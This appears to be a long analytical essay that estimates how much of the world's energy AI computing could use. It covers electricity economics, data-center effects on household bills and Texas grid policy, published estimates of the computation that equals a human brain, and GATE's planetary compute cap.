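Sharma counts computing's share of all energy, not just electricity, and gives 0.1% to 50% as the plausible long-run range without deriving it. The low end is below the 0.24% he gives for data centers in 2024. At the high end, half of the world's energy would yield about 3.7 TW of delivered electricity, slightly more than all electricity users combined get now. His tables use a narrower range of 1% to 10%, which he justifies briefly by saying that farms, factories and transport need most of the energy and that computing might plausibly reach a few percent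 by mid-century.

A single AI developer would get only part of any such share. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that a company could gather 10% to 40% of the existing AI data-center power supply for one training run, which is more cautious than assuming one company gets all of it.

Actual grids are better evidence than any of these. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centers use over 20% of Virginia's electricity. It also cites a projection that they will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from about 4.5% in 2024. So a grid can work with a share in Forethought's range. But Virginia's data centers serve customers far outside the state, and the whole world can't specialize that way. The IEA expects data centers to use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

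### What a kilowatt-hour is worth to different buyers

An AI company gets electricity by outbidding other buyers, so its share depends on how much it earns per kilowatt-hour (kWh). OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, when its data centers had a capacity of about 1.9 GW, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). At full capacity, they would use 16.6 TWh a year, which gives revenue of about $1.20 per kWh. Revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt each year from 2023 to 2025, based on the capacities in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*.

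Aluminium smelters earn much less per kWh. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kWh, according to AlCircle, and the bank ING expected a price of $2,900 a tonne in 2026, according to Webull's *AI Is Squeezing Aluminum And Limiting Clean Technology Advances*. At that price, smelters would earn about 21 cents per kWh, which also has to cover raw materials and wages.

For transport and heating, the table uses round prices and calculates when electricity would cost as much as the fuel it replaces.

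| Use of electricity | Calculation | Dollars per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's services | $20 billion ÷ 16.6 TWh | 1.20 |
| Electric car instead of petrol | $7 of petrol ÷ 18 kWh, both per 100 km | 0.39 |
| Aluminium | $2,900 ÷ 14,000 kWh | 0.21 |
| Heat pump instead of gas | 3 kWh of heat × $0.05 | 0.15 |

Data centers are already outbidding aluminium smelters for power in the United States. Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, said the company looks for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while data centers pay more than $100, S&P Global reports. At $100, the electricity needed to make aluminium would cost almost half of what the metal sells for. Century Aluminum sold its Hawesville smelter in Kentucky to TeraWulf, a data-center developer that wanted a site with a power contract, according to E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*. The sale went ahead despite a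 50% tariff on imported aluminium.

Most of the decline in American aluminum smelting came before the AI boom, so AI isn't the main cause. The number of smelters fell from 33 in 1980 to four as electricity prices rose, according to Canary Media (2026). Beerman said that Alcoa's existing smelters don't compete directly with data centers, but any new one would.

The table also understates how hard it would be to outbid households completely. A family might turn the thermostat down a degree if electricity cost 20 cents per kWh, but it would pay several dollars to keep the house from freezing. AI companies can therefore outbid the least valuable uses of electricity fairly cheaply, but each further percentage point of supply costs more. Bids also depend on income, so a poor household may need the power badly and still lose to a company, which is one reason governments intervene.

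### The cost of running a brain-equivalent

If AI systems could do the work of people, they could pay far more than OpenAI's revenue suggests. A brain-equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s draws 1 kilowatt on hardware that performs 1e12 FLOP/J:

1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 1e12 FLOP/J = 1,000 W

At 4 to 10 cents per kWh, the electricity costs 4 to 10 cents an hour. If the brain figure is 1e16 FLOP/s, which is also within the published range, the system draws 10 kilowatts and costs $0.40 to $1.00 an hour to power. Both costs are far below $30 an hour, a round figure for American pay.

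Hardware costs much more than electricity. Van Berkel's estimate of $35 billion to $60 billion for a 1 GW data center comes to $0.80 to $1.37 an hour for each kilowatt when spread over five years without interest. Buildings last longer than five years, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The last row of the table shows the system's earnings, assumed to be $30 an hour, minus the cost of the data center, all divided by the electricity used.

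| | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e16 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 kW | 10 kW |
| Electricity per hour | $0.04–0.10 | $0.40–1.00 |
| Data center per hour | $0.80–1.37 | $8.00–13.70 |
| Most it could pay per kWh | $28.60–29.20 | $1.60–2.20 |

With the lower brain figure, AI could outbid almost any other use of electricity. With the higher one, it would still outbid cars and smelters if it earned American wages, but it couldn't cover its costs in work that pays less than about $8 an hour, as much of the world's work does. Both cases assume that a brain-equivalent can do a person's job.

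### Chips cost more than power

Estimates of how much of a data center's construction cost goes to chips differ widely. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives 60% to 70%, while van Berkel's figures put all computing hardware at about a third. Spread over five years, that range comes to between $2.4 billion and $8.4 billion a year per gigawatt, or 4 to 14 times the electricity cost of about $0.6 billion a year.

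Company accounts show a similar pattern. According to AI World, electricity made up only 1.6% of 2023 expenses at AI companies that run their own data centers, compared with around 15% at companies that only operate data centers. AI World also describes a model by Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, who conclude that chip supply limited American AI output in 2024 and that electricity could become the limit by 2028.

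Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost of AI computing by only about 5% to 8%, while the same increase might force a smelter to close. This small effect on total cost explains why data centers can sign contracts at $100 per megawatt-hour ($0.10 per kWh), but it doesn't mean they could pay the full $1.20 per kWh that OpenAI earns.

Subtracting the data center's cost of $0.80 to $1.37 per kWh leaves between a loss of 17 cents and a surplus of 40 cents. At 2025 revenues, a company deciding whether to build another data center might not outbid the driver of an electric car for power. But once it has bought the chips, it would pay almost $1.20 per kWh to keep them running, so companies can bid much more to power existing data centers than planned ones. Companies have also been building ahead of revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still spends more than it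 earns, so part of its current demand for power depends on investors' expectations.

### How plentiful AI labour lowers the bid

The price AI operators can pay for electricity should fall as the number of AI systems grows. Companies would use the first systems for the most valuable work, and later ones would do less valuable work or compete for the same customers.

Suppose AI labour starts at $30 an hour and its price falls by 30% each time the amount of it doubles. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, the price would be about 85 cents an hour. That would barely cover the cost of the data center if each system draws 1 kilowatt. If each draws 10 kilowatts, the price would fall below the cost of the data center after four doublings. The 30% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how quickly the price of such labour would fall.

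Total revenue gives another check on the assumed shares. If every kilowatt-hour had to earn $1.20, as OpenAI's did in 2025:

- 10% of the world's electricity would require $3.8 trillion a year.
- 30% would require $11.4 trillion, about a tenth of world output.
- Half of all energy, the top of Sharma's range, would require about $38 trillion, or a third of world output.

AI could, it seems, use ten percent of all energy without a complete change in the economy. Thirty percent would probably require AI to replace a large part of human work, and half would require either enormous growth or much cheaper chips.

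Cheaper chips would change these figures a lot. If a new chip did ten times as much work for the same price and power, each system would cost a tenth as much to run, so AI could keep expanding after its hourly earnings had fallen by 90%. But other uses of energy would also become more valuable. A million AI engineers could design many buildings and aircraft, and people would want more metal, fuel and cement to make them. AI's share would stop growing once an extra kilowatt-hour earned as much in those uses as in a data center. This is a good reason to doubt shares close to 100%, but it doesn't determine whether the share would stop at 10% or 60%.

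### Other large industries and wartime

No single industry today uses close to 30% of the world's electricity. The world produces about 73 million tonnes of aluminium a year, so smelting uses roughly 1,000 TWh, or 3% of the world's electricity. The steel industry uses about 8% of the energy delivered to final users, mostly as coal.

In some countries, a single industry uses a much larger share of the electricity. The chipmaker TSMC uses roughly 10% of Taiwan's. Aluminium smelters use about two-thirds of Iceland's, but Iceland has few people and far more hydroelectric and geothermal power than they need. Both places export what they make, as Virginia exports computing.

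Governments can also shift resources quickly when they think survival depends on it. American military spending rose from about 2% of national output in 1940 to about 40% in 1944. In the mid-1950s, plants enriching uranium for the government used roughly a tenth of American electricity. Sharma finds that planned AI spending exceeds the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. But today's economy is many times larger, and AI investment as a share of output remains far below wartime military spending. A government that saw AI as a matter of national survival might allocate 10% or more of its electricity to it, but people accepted rationing in the 1940s because of a war, and might not accept it for AI without one.

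### Effects on household bills

Voters are more likely to resist data centers if they think AI is raising their electricity bills. So far, most studies of American electricity prices find little effect, or even a small reduction.

Watten and colleagues estimate that data centers lowered household electricity rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Much of a bill pays for power lines and plants that cost the same however much people use, and a large new customer spreads that cost over more kilowatt-hours. Developers might also build data centers where power is already cheap, so the researchers used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947 to isolate the effect of data centers on rates. Data centers need fibre-optic cables, which follow those highways, but an old road plan should have little direct effect on today's electricity prices. The statistical link between highways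 and data centers is fairly weak, which makes the 6% estimate uncertain. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, an institute funded largely by electricity companies.

Simpler comparisons point the same way. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, according to a Berkeley Lab study described by the American Public Power Association. Slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group put the fall at over 1 cent per kWh in the states with the highest growth. The Institute for Energy Research's *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026) finds no significant correlation between the number of data centers in a state and its electricity prices, but the institute is an advocacy group, and a correlation can't show what prices would have been without the data centers. However, a Georgia Tech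 working paper found a small average price increase in some counties after their first data center arrived, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

Data centers have clearly raised one part of electricity bills in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plant owners to be available when demand is high, and it spreads the cost across all customers. E3, a consultancy, attributes about half of the increase in these payments between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions to growing demand, mostly from data centers.

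Future effects could be larger, because the grids of 2019 to 2024 had more room for new customers. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas that would add 38.9 GW by 2030. The projects would raise household electricity prices by 1.64 cents per kWh in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Across five years of weather data, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

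About 68% of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and 32% from charges for new power lines. Making data centers pay for their own grid connections would therefore leave most of the increase in place. Building gas plants beside them does more, cutting the increase to 0.92 cents. Cancelled projects might help less than people expect, because even with only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase is still 60% as large.

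Watten and colleagues accept that shortages could reverse their result. The risks they list in their summary of the study include turbine backlogs, scarce transformers, and data centers that never arrive after a utility has built for them. The two studies are compatible because one measures modest growth in the past and the other models very fast growth on a crowded grid.

### Local opposition and the Texas pause

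Roughly 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near them, according to polling that Watten and colleagues cite. Many cities and towns have imposed moratoriums, and legislators in several states have proposed bans. Opponents care about noise, air pollution and water use as well as electricity bills, so evidence that electricity prices haven't risen may not change many minds.

Texas shows how quickly this opposition can affect the grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that by August 2026, large customers had requested 474 GW from ERCOT, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requested power was for data centers. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited the projects' finances, ownership, and use of power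 and water.

Much of the 474 GW will never be built. Texas's chief utility regulator said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026). Developers had to deposit $50,000 per megawatt to join ERCOT's first study of new requests (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). That is about 0.1% of what a data center costs to build, so it gives them little reason to drop doubtful projects.

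Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits in September, then lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa. She had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The environmental agency resumed reviews in mid-November anyway, and the first new permit apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. By 3 December, 95% of the projects had answered the audit, but only six agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027.

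### Paying for power, or bringing it

Governments have mostly tried to make data centers cover their own costs instead of banning them. Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) requires large customers to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to accept being cut off in an emergency. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Draft Texas rules would let the state keep 80% of what remains of a developer's deposit after costs if the project withdraws, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). This would protect households from some of the cost of building for customers who withdraw.

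Such rules probably won't reduce AI's share of energy much, because electricity is a small part of its costs. A developer can pay for a new power line, or even twice as much for electricity, and still find the project worthwhile. Data centers that generate all their own power may also have been exempt from Abbott's pause on connections. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead are those with their own power and a customer, such as a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. On-site gas plants still compete with other buyers for fuel and turbines, so they shift some demand from the electricity market to the gas market.

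Refusing permission is a much stronger limit than charging more, but national governments have been reluctant to do it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Britain has created "AI Growth Zones", where developers get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. But American states and towns control most land use, and Texas largely controls its own grid, so a governor there could stop new connections even while the White House was trying to speed them up.

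## How much computation equals one human brain

Published estimates of the computation that equals one human brain run from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, though the usual figures are 1e15 or 1e16. The range is this wide partly because "brain-equivalent" can mean either enough computation to do the tasks a brain does or enough to simulate the brain itself. Simulation takes far more, because it also has to calculate chemical and electrical details that may not affect what a person says or does. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a chip takes many more operations than the chip performs.

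The estimate used for the brain's computation can matter more than the choice of power source. At 1e12 FLOP/J, one brain-equivalent needs 1 kilowatt if the estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s, but 1 gigawatt if it is 1e21 FLOP/s, which is almost as much as the largest AI data center uses.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 1e21. The true minimum could be lower than any of his estimates, a limit he compares to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a new bridge but not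 how few would do.

He puts the most weight on counting signals between neurons. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his own shorter summary, gives the steps:

1. The brain has about 1e11 neurons, joined by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.
2. Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal on the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP.
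4. The whole brain therefore needs 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Older estimates of the brain's computation often assumed that neurons fire 10 to 200 times a second. That assumption alone raises the total by a factor of ten or more, whatever each signal is taken to do.

The count also has to cover learning and the brain's slower chemical signals. Learning adds significant uncertainty, but Carlsmith doubts that the other signals add much. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them.

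Some evidence suggests a higher number. One research group needed a large neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single cortical neuron, and running a network of that size for every neuron would take 1e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this little weight because the network predicts the neuron's voltage and spike timing very precisely, and a smaller one might be adequate. He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model might not need to represent each one.

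### Comparing brain regions with algorithms

Another of his methods starts with the computation needed for a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 1e9 calculations a second. The brain is 1e3 to 1e6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells are higher, at 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina and 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain.

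Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times more computation, and the task would occupy 1% of the visual cortex, which contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. That gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his values for the extra computation and the share of the visual cortex "very made-up", and other choices give results from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

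### Energy and communication in the brain

The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on how much it computes. It runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is 3e-21 joules per bit erased, so it can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. That would allow about 1e21 FLOP/s if each 8-bit FLOP erased only 8 bits, or about 1e19 FLOP/s if each erased roughly 500, as in an ordinary digital multiplier.

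The Landauer limit doesn't set a strict cap on the computation needed to replace a brain, because the brain might do something useful without erasing many bits. Carlsmith is more persuaded by the inefficiency of the brain's parts. Breaking down one molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 36 times the Landauer limit, and a typical cortical spike uses billions of times the limit. If a useful operation needs at least one molecule of ATP, about 1e20 FLOP/s should be enough to replace a brain.

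He also reports two attempts to infer the brain's computation from how much it communicates, neither of which he checked in detail. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes a second over short distances and 1e9 over long ones. An NVIDIA V100 chip moves more over both distances and performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so perhaps the brain performs no more than that. The research group AI Impacts instead compared the rate of the brain's signals with the rate at which supercomputers follow connections when searching a network. The supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP per connection, which gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

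The central figures in the table are geometric midpoints, except that the visual-cortex row gives Carlsmith's middle case.

| Method | Range (FLOP/s) | Central figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signals across synapses | 1e13–1e17 | 1e15 |
| Retina, edges and motion only | 1e12–1e15 | 3e13 |
| Retina, neural-network models | 1e16–1e20 | 1e18 |
| Visual cortex | 1e13–3e17 | 1e15–1e16 |
| Energy use | at most 1e19–7e21 | none |
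| Communication, compared with one chip | at most 1e14 | none |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 1e16–3e17 | 5e16 |

The agreement between the synapse and visual-cortex estimates supports 1e15 less than it appears to, because Carlsmith chose two of the visual-cortex inputs with little evidence. His experts weren't a representative sample either, and he suspects they leaned towards low numbers. Neuroscientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. If researchers can't yet tell which details of 302 neurons matter, any compute estimate for the human brain's 1e11 neurons is tentative.

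### Simulations and the wider range

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, used a range of 3e13 to 1e25 FLOP/s for one human brain, with a median of 1e18, and warned that the underlying estimates were very inaccurate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* now gives a range of 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, though the group hasn't substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

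Most of the high numbers are estimates of the computation needed to simulate the brain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 1e18 FLOP/s for simulating a network of spiking neurons, 1e22 for including the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail, and 1e25 for including their metabolism. Carlsmith notes that they also considered simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, which would take 1e43. At the low end of the survey, the engineer Eric Drexler compared AI systems with brain functions of similar scope and concluded that a machine performing 1e15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. Grace's median of 1e18 mixes answers to two different questions, so it is a poor choice for estimating how many AI workers a power supply could run.

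Sharma uses 1e16 FLOP/s, with a range of 1e15 to 1e17. He gets the low end by counting only the spikes that cross synapses. He says computation in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's signals, raises the figure, and chemical signals and glia raise it further. Carlsmith's range already allows for some computation in dendrites, and his evidence on glia and neuropeptides suggests they add little. The case for 1e15 is therefore somewhat better argued, but the evidence can't exclude 1e16.

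The number also depends on what counts as an operation. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count several kinds of event in the same brain:

| Event counted | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Information in the neurons' spikes | a few times 1e12 |
| A neuron or synapse firing | 1e15–1e18 |
| A neurotransmitter molecule released or bound | 1e19 |
| Chemical reactions in the whole body, for comparison | 1e20–1e22 |

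Lloyd and Reilly reach 1e19 by multiplying 1e11 neurons, 1e3 synapses per neuron, 1e4 molecules per firing and 10 firings a second. The firing rate is at least ten times Carlsmith's. More importantly, the 10,000 molecules that a synapse releases together may convey only one number to the next neuron, and a computer could represent that number with one multiplication. Their figure estimates how much chemistry happens in the brain, and a machine that does the brain's work needn't reproduce all of it.

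### Measuring AI models instead

We can avoid the brain entirely by asking how much power a present AI model needs to produce words at a human pace. Multiplying two numbers gives the answer:

power per AI instance (W) = joules per token × tokens per second

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens a second. Thought has no agreed speed, so the calculations below assume 10 tokens a second, about three times the pace of speech.

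Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the small model in the table below, is the best direct measurement available of joules per token. That model used 7.2e9 FLOP per token. A model normally performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, which accounts for 3.4e9 of the total. The rest probably came from processing earlier tokens in the conversation.

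That model is much smaller than the ones most people use. The estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT question is a better guide to the larger models, although it isn't a measurement. For a 500-token answer, that is about 2.2 joules per token.

| System | Joules per token | Watts at 3.3 tokens/s | Watts at 10 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, sixteen users | 0.35 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Small model, one user | 0.99 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
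| ChatGPT, 500-token answers | 2.2 | 7 | 22 |

A ChatGPT-like instance running at 10 tokens a second therefore uses about 22 watts, compared with 1,000 watts for a brain-equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s. The same power station could run about 46 times as many instances as brain-equivalents, or 460 times as many if a brain-equivalent needs Sharma's figure of 1e16 FLOP/s.

The difference in computation is larger still. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would perform about 2e11 FLOP per token, or 2e12 FLOP/s at the assumed pace of thought, which is 500 times less than 1e15 FLOP/s. At 2.2 joules per token, it would perform about 1e11 FLOP per joule. Sharma says large services on recent chips reach 1e12 to 1e13 FLOP per joule, but he doesn't cite a measurement. If he is right, an instance of this model would need only 0.2 to 2 watts.

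### Shared chips, memory and long reasoning

These wattages assume that operators keep their chips busy. Serving many users at once, called batching, spreads the energy used to read the model's weights across all the users, which helps explain why serving sixteen users together cut the small model's energy per token by almost two-thirds. A 500-watt chip that served only one instance at human speed would sit idle most of the time, and if it kept drawing full power, that instance would take 500 watts.

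Memory is a bigger problem for a model as large as the brain. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* assumes 1e15 bits of connection weights, stored about 3 centimetres from the arithmetic circuits. Moving all of them that distance takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The post estimates that holding the weights would take about 1,000 GPUs from 2021, which together could run 1,000 copies of the model. If each transfer of the weights served all the copies, moving the weights would take only 300 watts per copy.

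But copies can share a reading only if their weights are identical. Learning on the job changes a human employee's synapses. If AI workers learned by changing their weights, each would need its own set, and much of the saving from batching would disappear. They could instead keep notes or change only a small part of the model. In the brain, each synapse both stores a weight and does arithmetic with it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel. The post estimates that this is 10,000 times more efficient. Chips with the same design might therefore need only about 30 watts for data movement, even without batching.

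Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply, which multiplies the energy per answer. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a 500-token answer, the energy rises 21-fold, from 1,100 joules to about 23,000. The effect on power depends on how long the user is willing to wait. At 10 tokens a second, the instance still draws 22 watts, but the answer takes 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds. Producing it in 50 seconds would take about 450 watts. The actual energy use would be somewhat higher, because each new token requires more computation as the text gets longer.

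### Comparison with the brain's 20 watts

The two approaches disagree about whether AI uses more power than a brain. Hardware that performs 1e12 FLOP/J needs 50 times as much power as a brain if matching the brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s, and 500 times as much if it takes 1e16. Sharma says that a 20-watt brain outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware, but his range of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s implies 1 to 100 kilowatts at this efficiency. The ChatGPT-like instance uses 7 to 22 watts, about the same as the brain or less.

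The instance does a much narrower range of tasks than the brain, though. While a person talks, the brain also sees, controls the body and forms memories, and about 40% of its energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling. An AI worker that handled video, controlled a robot and learned continuously would probably need far more than 22 watts.

Better chips could close most of the energy-efficiency gap with the brain. Ho and colleagues estimate a CMOS ceiling of 2.9e14 FLOP/J for 16-bit arithmetic, at which a brain-equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s would take 3.4 watts. *Brain Efficiency* implies 3 to 30 watts, because it argues that a 300-watt GPU of 2021 already had about the brain's rate of operations and that GPUs were 10 to 100 times less efficient than physics allows. It also argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for its size. If so, digital hardware could match the brain's efficiency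 but probably couldn't surpass it by much.

### Stiefel and Coggan's much higher figure

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that an AI much more intelligent than humans is very unlikely with present computer designs because of the energy it would need. They estimate that it would need between 9.7e14 watts, which is 50 times the world's present energy use, and 7.8e24 watts, which is 2% of the Sun's output.

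Their starting point is the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than life. They scale this up as follows:

1. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so the power rises to 2.7 gigawatts.
2. They compare this with the brain's power use, which they put at 12 watts, and conclude that the brain is 9e8 times more efficient.
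3. Running the simulation at the speed of life multiplies the ratio by 30,000, to 2.7e13.
4. A superintelligence should surpass a human by a factor of three, because a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Multiplying 12 watts by 2.7e13 and by 3 gives 9.7e14 watts.
5. For the higher figure, they multiply by 8 billion, because a superintelligence might have to outdo all of humanity together.

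The second step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25e8, a quarter of their ratio, so the lower total should be 2.4e14 watts.

The larger question is whether AI needs as much computation as a detailed brain simulation. Stiefel and Coggan believe that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, and they think their estimate is too low because the Blue Brain simulation leaves out many processes inside cells. The simulation's stated speed and running time imply about 4e23 FLOP/s for a human brain, 400 million times Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. A model that reproduced those signals could omit most of the chemistry.

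Sandberg had already objected more broadly to this kind of reasoning in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). He argued that a newly designed AI might work directly with high-level representations instead of billions of neural firings, so its energy use may have little to do with the energy needed to simulate a brain. Language models are some evidence for this, since they write useful text on a tiny fraction of that energy. Stiefel and Coggan don't accept written text as evidence of human-level intelligence, because they require an AI to match the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. But they offer little evidence that those abilities need a trillion times more energy than writing does.

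Their conclusion also depends on how exactly the brain must be imitated. They allow that a less exact imitation might be 1,000 times more efficient, but say that this wouldn't solve the problem. With their arithmetic corrected, it would cut the lower estimate to 240 gigawatts, a fifth of the American generating capacity they use for comparison. That is an enormous amount of power for one AI system, but it doesn't support their claim that any reasonable assumptions would put the requirement orders of magnitude beyond the capacity of a large industrial country. The total is out of reach only because they require one system to outdo 8 billion people at once.

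### Ability, speed and working hours

A computer with as many FLOP/s as a brain won't necessarily do what a brain does. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4e17 FLOP/s in 2020, enough for 400 brain-equivalents at 1e15 FLOP/s each, but nobody had software that would make it do the work of 400 people. Creating such software also takes computation. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that used 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and a billion times as much to train. Better software can also reduce the computation a task needs, so the number of useful AI workers could grow while the number of brain-equivalents stayed the same.

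FLOP/s alone doesn't determine how fast an AI thinks. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips switch about a billion times a second. In principle, 1e16 FLOP/s could run ten systems that each need 1e15 FLOP/s to match human speed, or one such system at ten times human speed. Ten systems would be better for answering separate customers, while one fast system would be better for a long proof in which each step depends on the last. The fast system would probably use more energy than the ten combined, because the chip would have to read the weights ten times as often for a single user.

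Comparing brain-equivalents with the number of people in the labour force understates the hours of work that AI could supply, even if each system were exactly as capable and as fast as a person. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 22%. An AI instance that ran all year would work as many hours as 4.6 such people.

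## Published estimates of total AI compute, put in the same units

Sharma's bounds on AI compute run from 2e25 FLOP/s, for today's energy supply and chips, to 4e49 FLOP/s, for the same chips powered by a whole galaxy. Even bounds for the Earth alone differ by almost ten orders of magnitude. The published figures are hard to compare because some authors count operations per year, some count brains, and some give only multiples of present AI. Converting them to FLOP/s shows that authors disagree more about future chips than about the energy available on Earth.

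### How GATE derives its cap

*GATE* limits all the world's AI hardware to 2e38 FLOP a year. Its parameter appendix gives the derivation:

1. A perfect radiator the size of the Earth, at 300 kelvin, gives off about 5e24 joules a year.
2. Computing can use 1% of that, or 5e22 joules.
3. The best possible CMOS chips perform 5e15 FLOP/J.
4. Multiplying the two gives 2.5e38 FLOP a year, which the appendix states as 2e38.

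The cap of 2e38 FLOP per year equals 6.3e30 FLOP/s. If one brain-equivalent is 1e15 FLOP/s, that is 6.3e15 brain-equivalents, or about 800,000 for every person alive. At 1e16 FLOP/s each, it is 6.3e14, or about 80,000 per person. In the economic model, usable compute levels off as it approaches this cap.

A footnote in the main text reaches 2e38 from different inputs, using 4e15 FLOP/J and 1% of the sunlight the Earth receives instead of 1% of the heat it gives off. The cap probably came from the footnote's efficiency, since 4e15 times 5e22 is exactly 2e38. The ends of GATE's efficiency range, 1.6e14 and 1e17 FLOP/J, also lie two standard deviations from 4e15, not from 5e15. The 25% discrepancy is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

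The heat figure is also rough. A perfect radiator at 300 kelvin would give off 7.4e24 joules a year, about 50% more than the appendix states. The real Earth gives off less because greenhouse gases hold some of the heat in. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), the Earth receives 5.5e24 joules of sunlight a year and reflects 30% of it. The remaining 3.8e24 joules must eventually leave as heat. Taking 1% of that figure would lower the cap slightly, to 1.5e38 FLOP a year.

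The reason for the 1% matters more than its exact size, because a limit on added heat applies to fusion but mostly exempts solar panels, while a limit on collected sunlight depends on how much land people are willing to cover. Panels of 20% efficiency on 30% of the world's land would supply the 1.6e15 watts in GATE's cap, so a solar-powered civilization could reach about three times the cap by covering all the land. A civilization that used fusion plants with steam turbines would have to stop earlier, at about 2e30 FLOP/s, because the plants' waste heat counts toward the limit.

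### GATE's range and a lower published total

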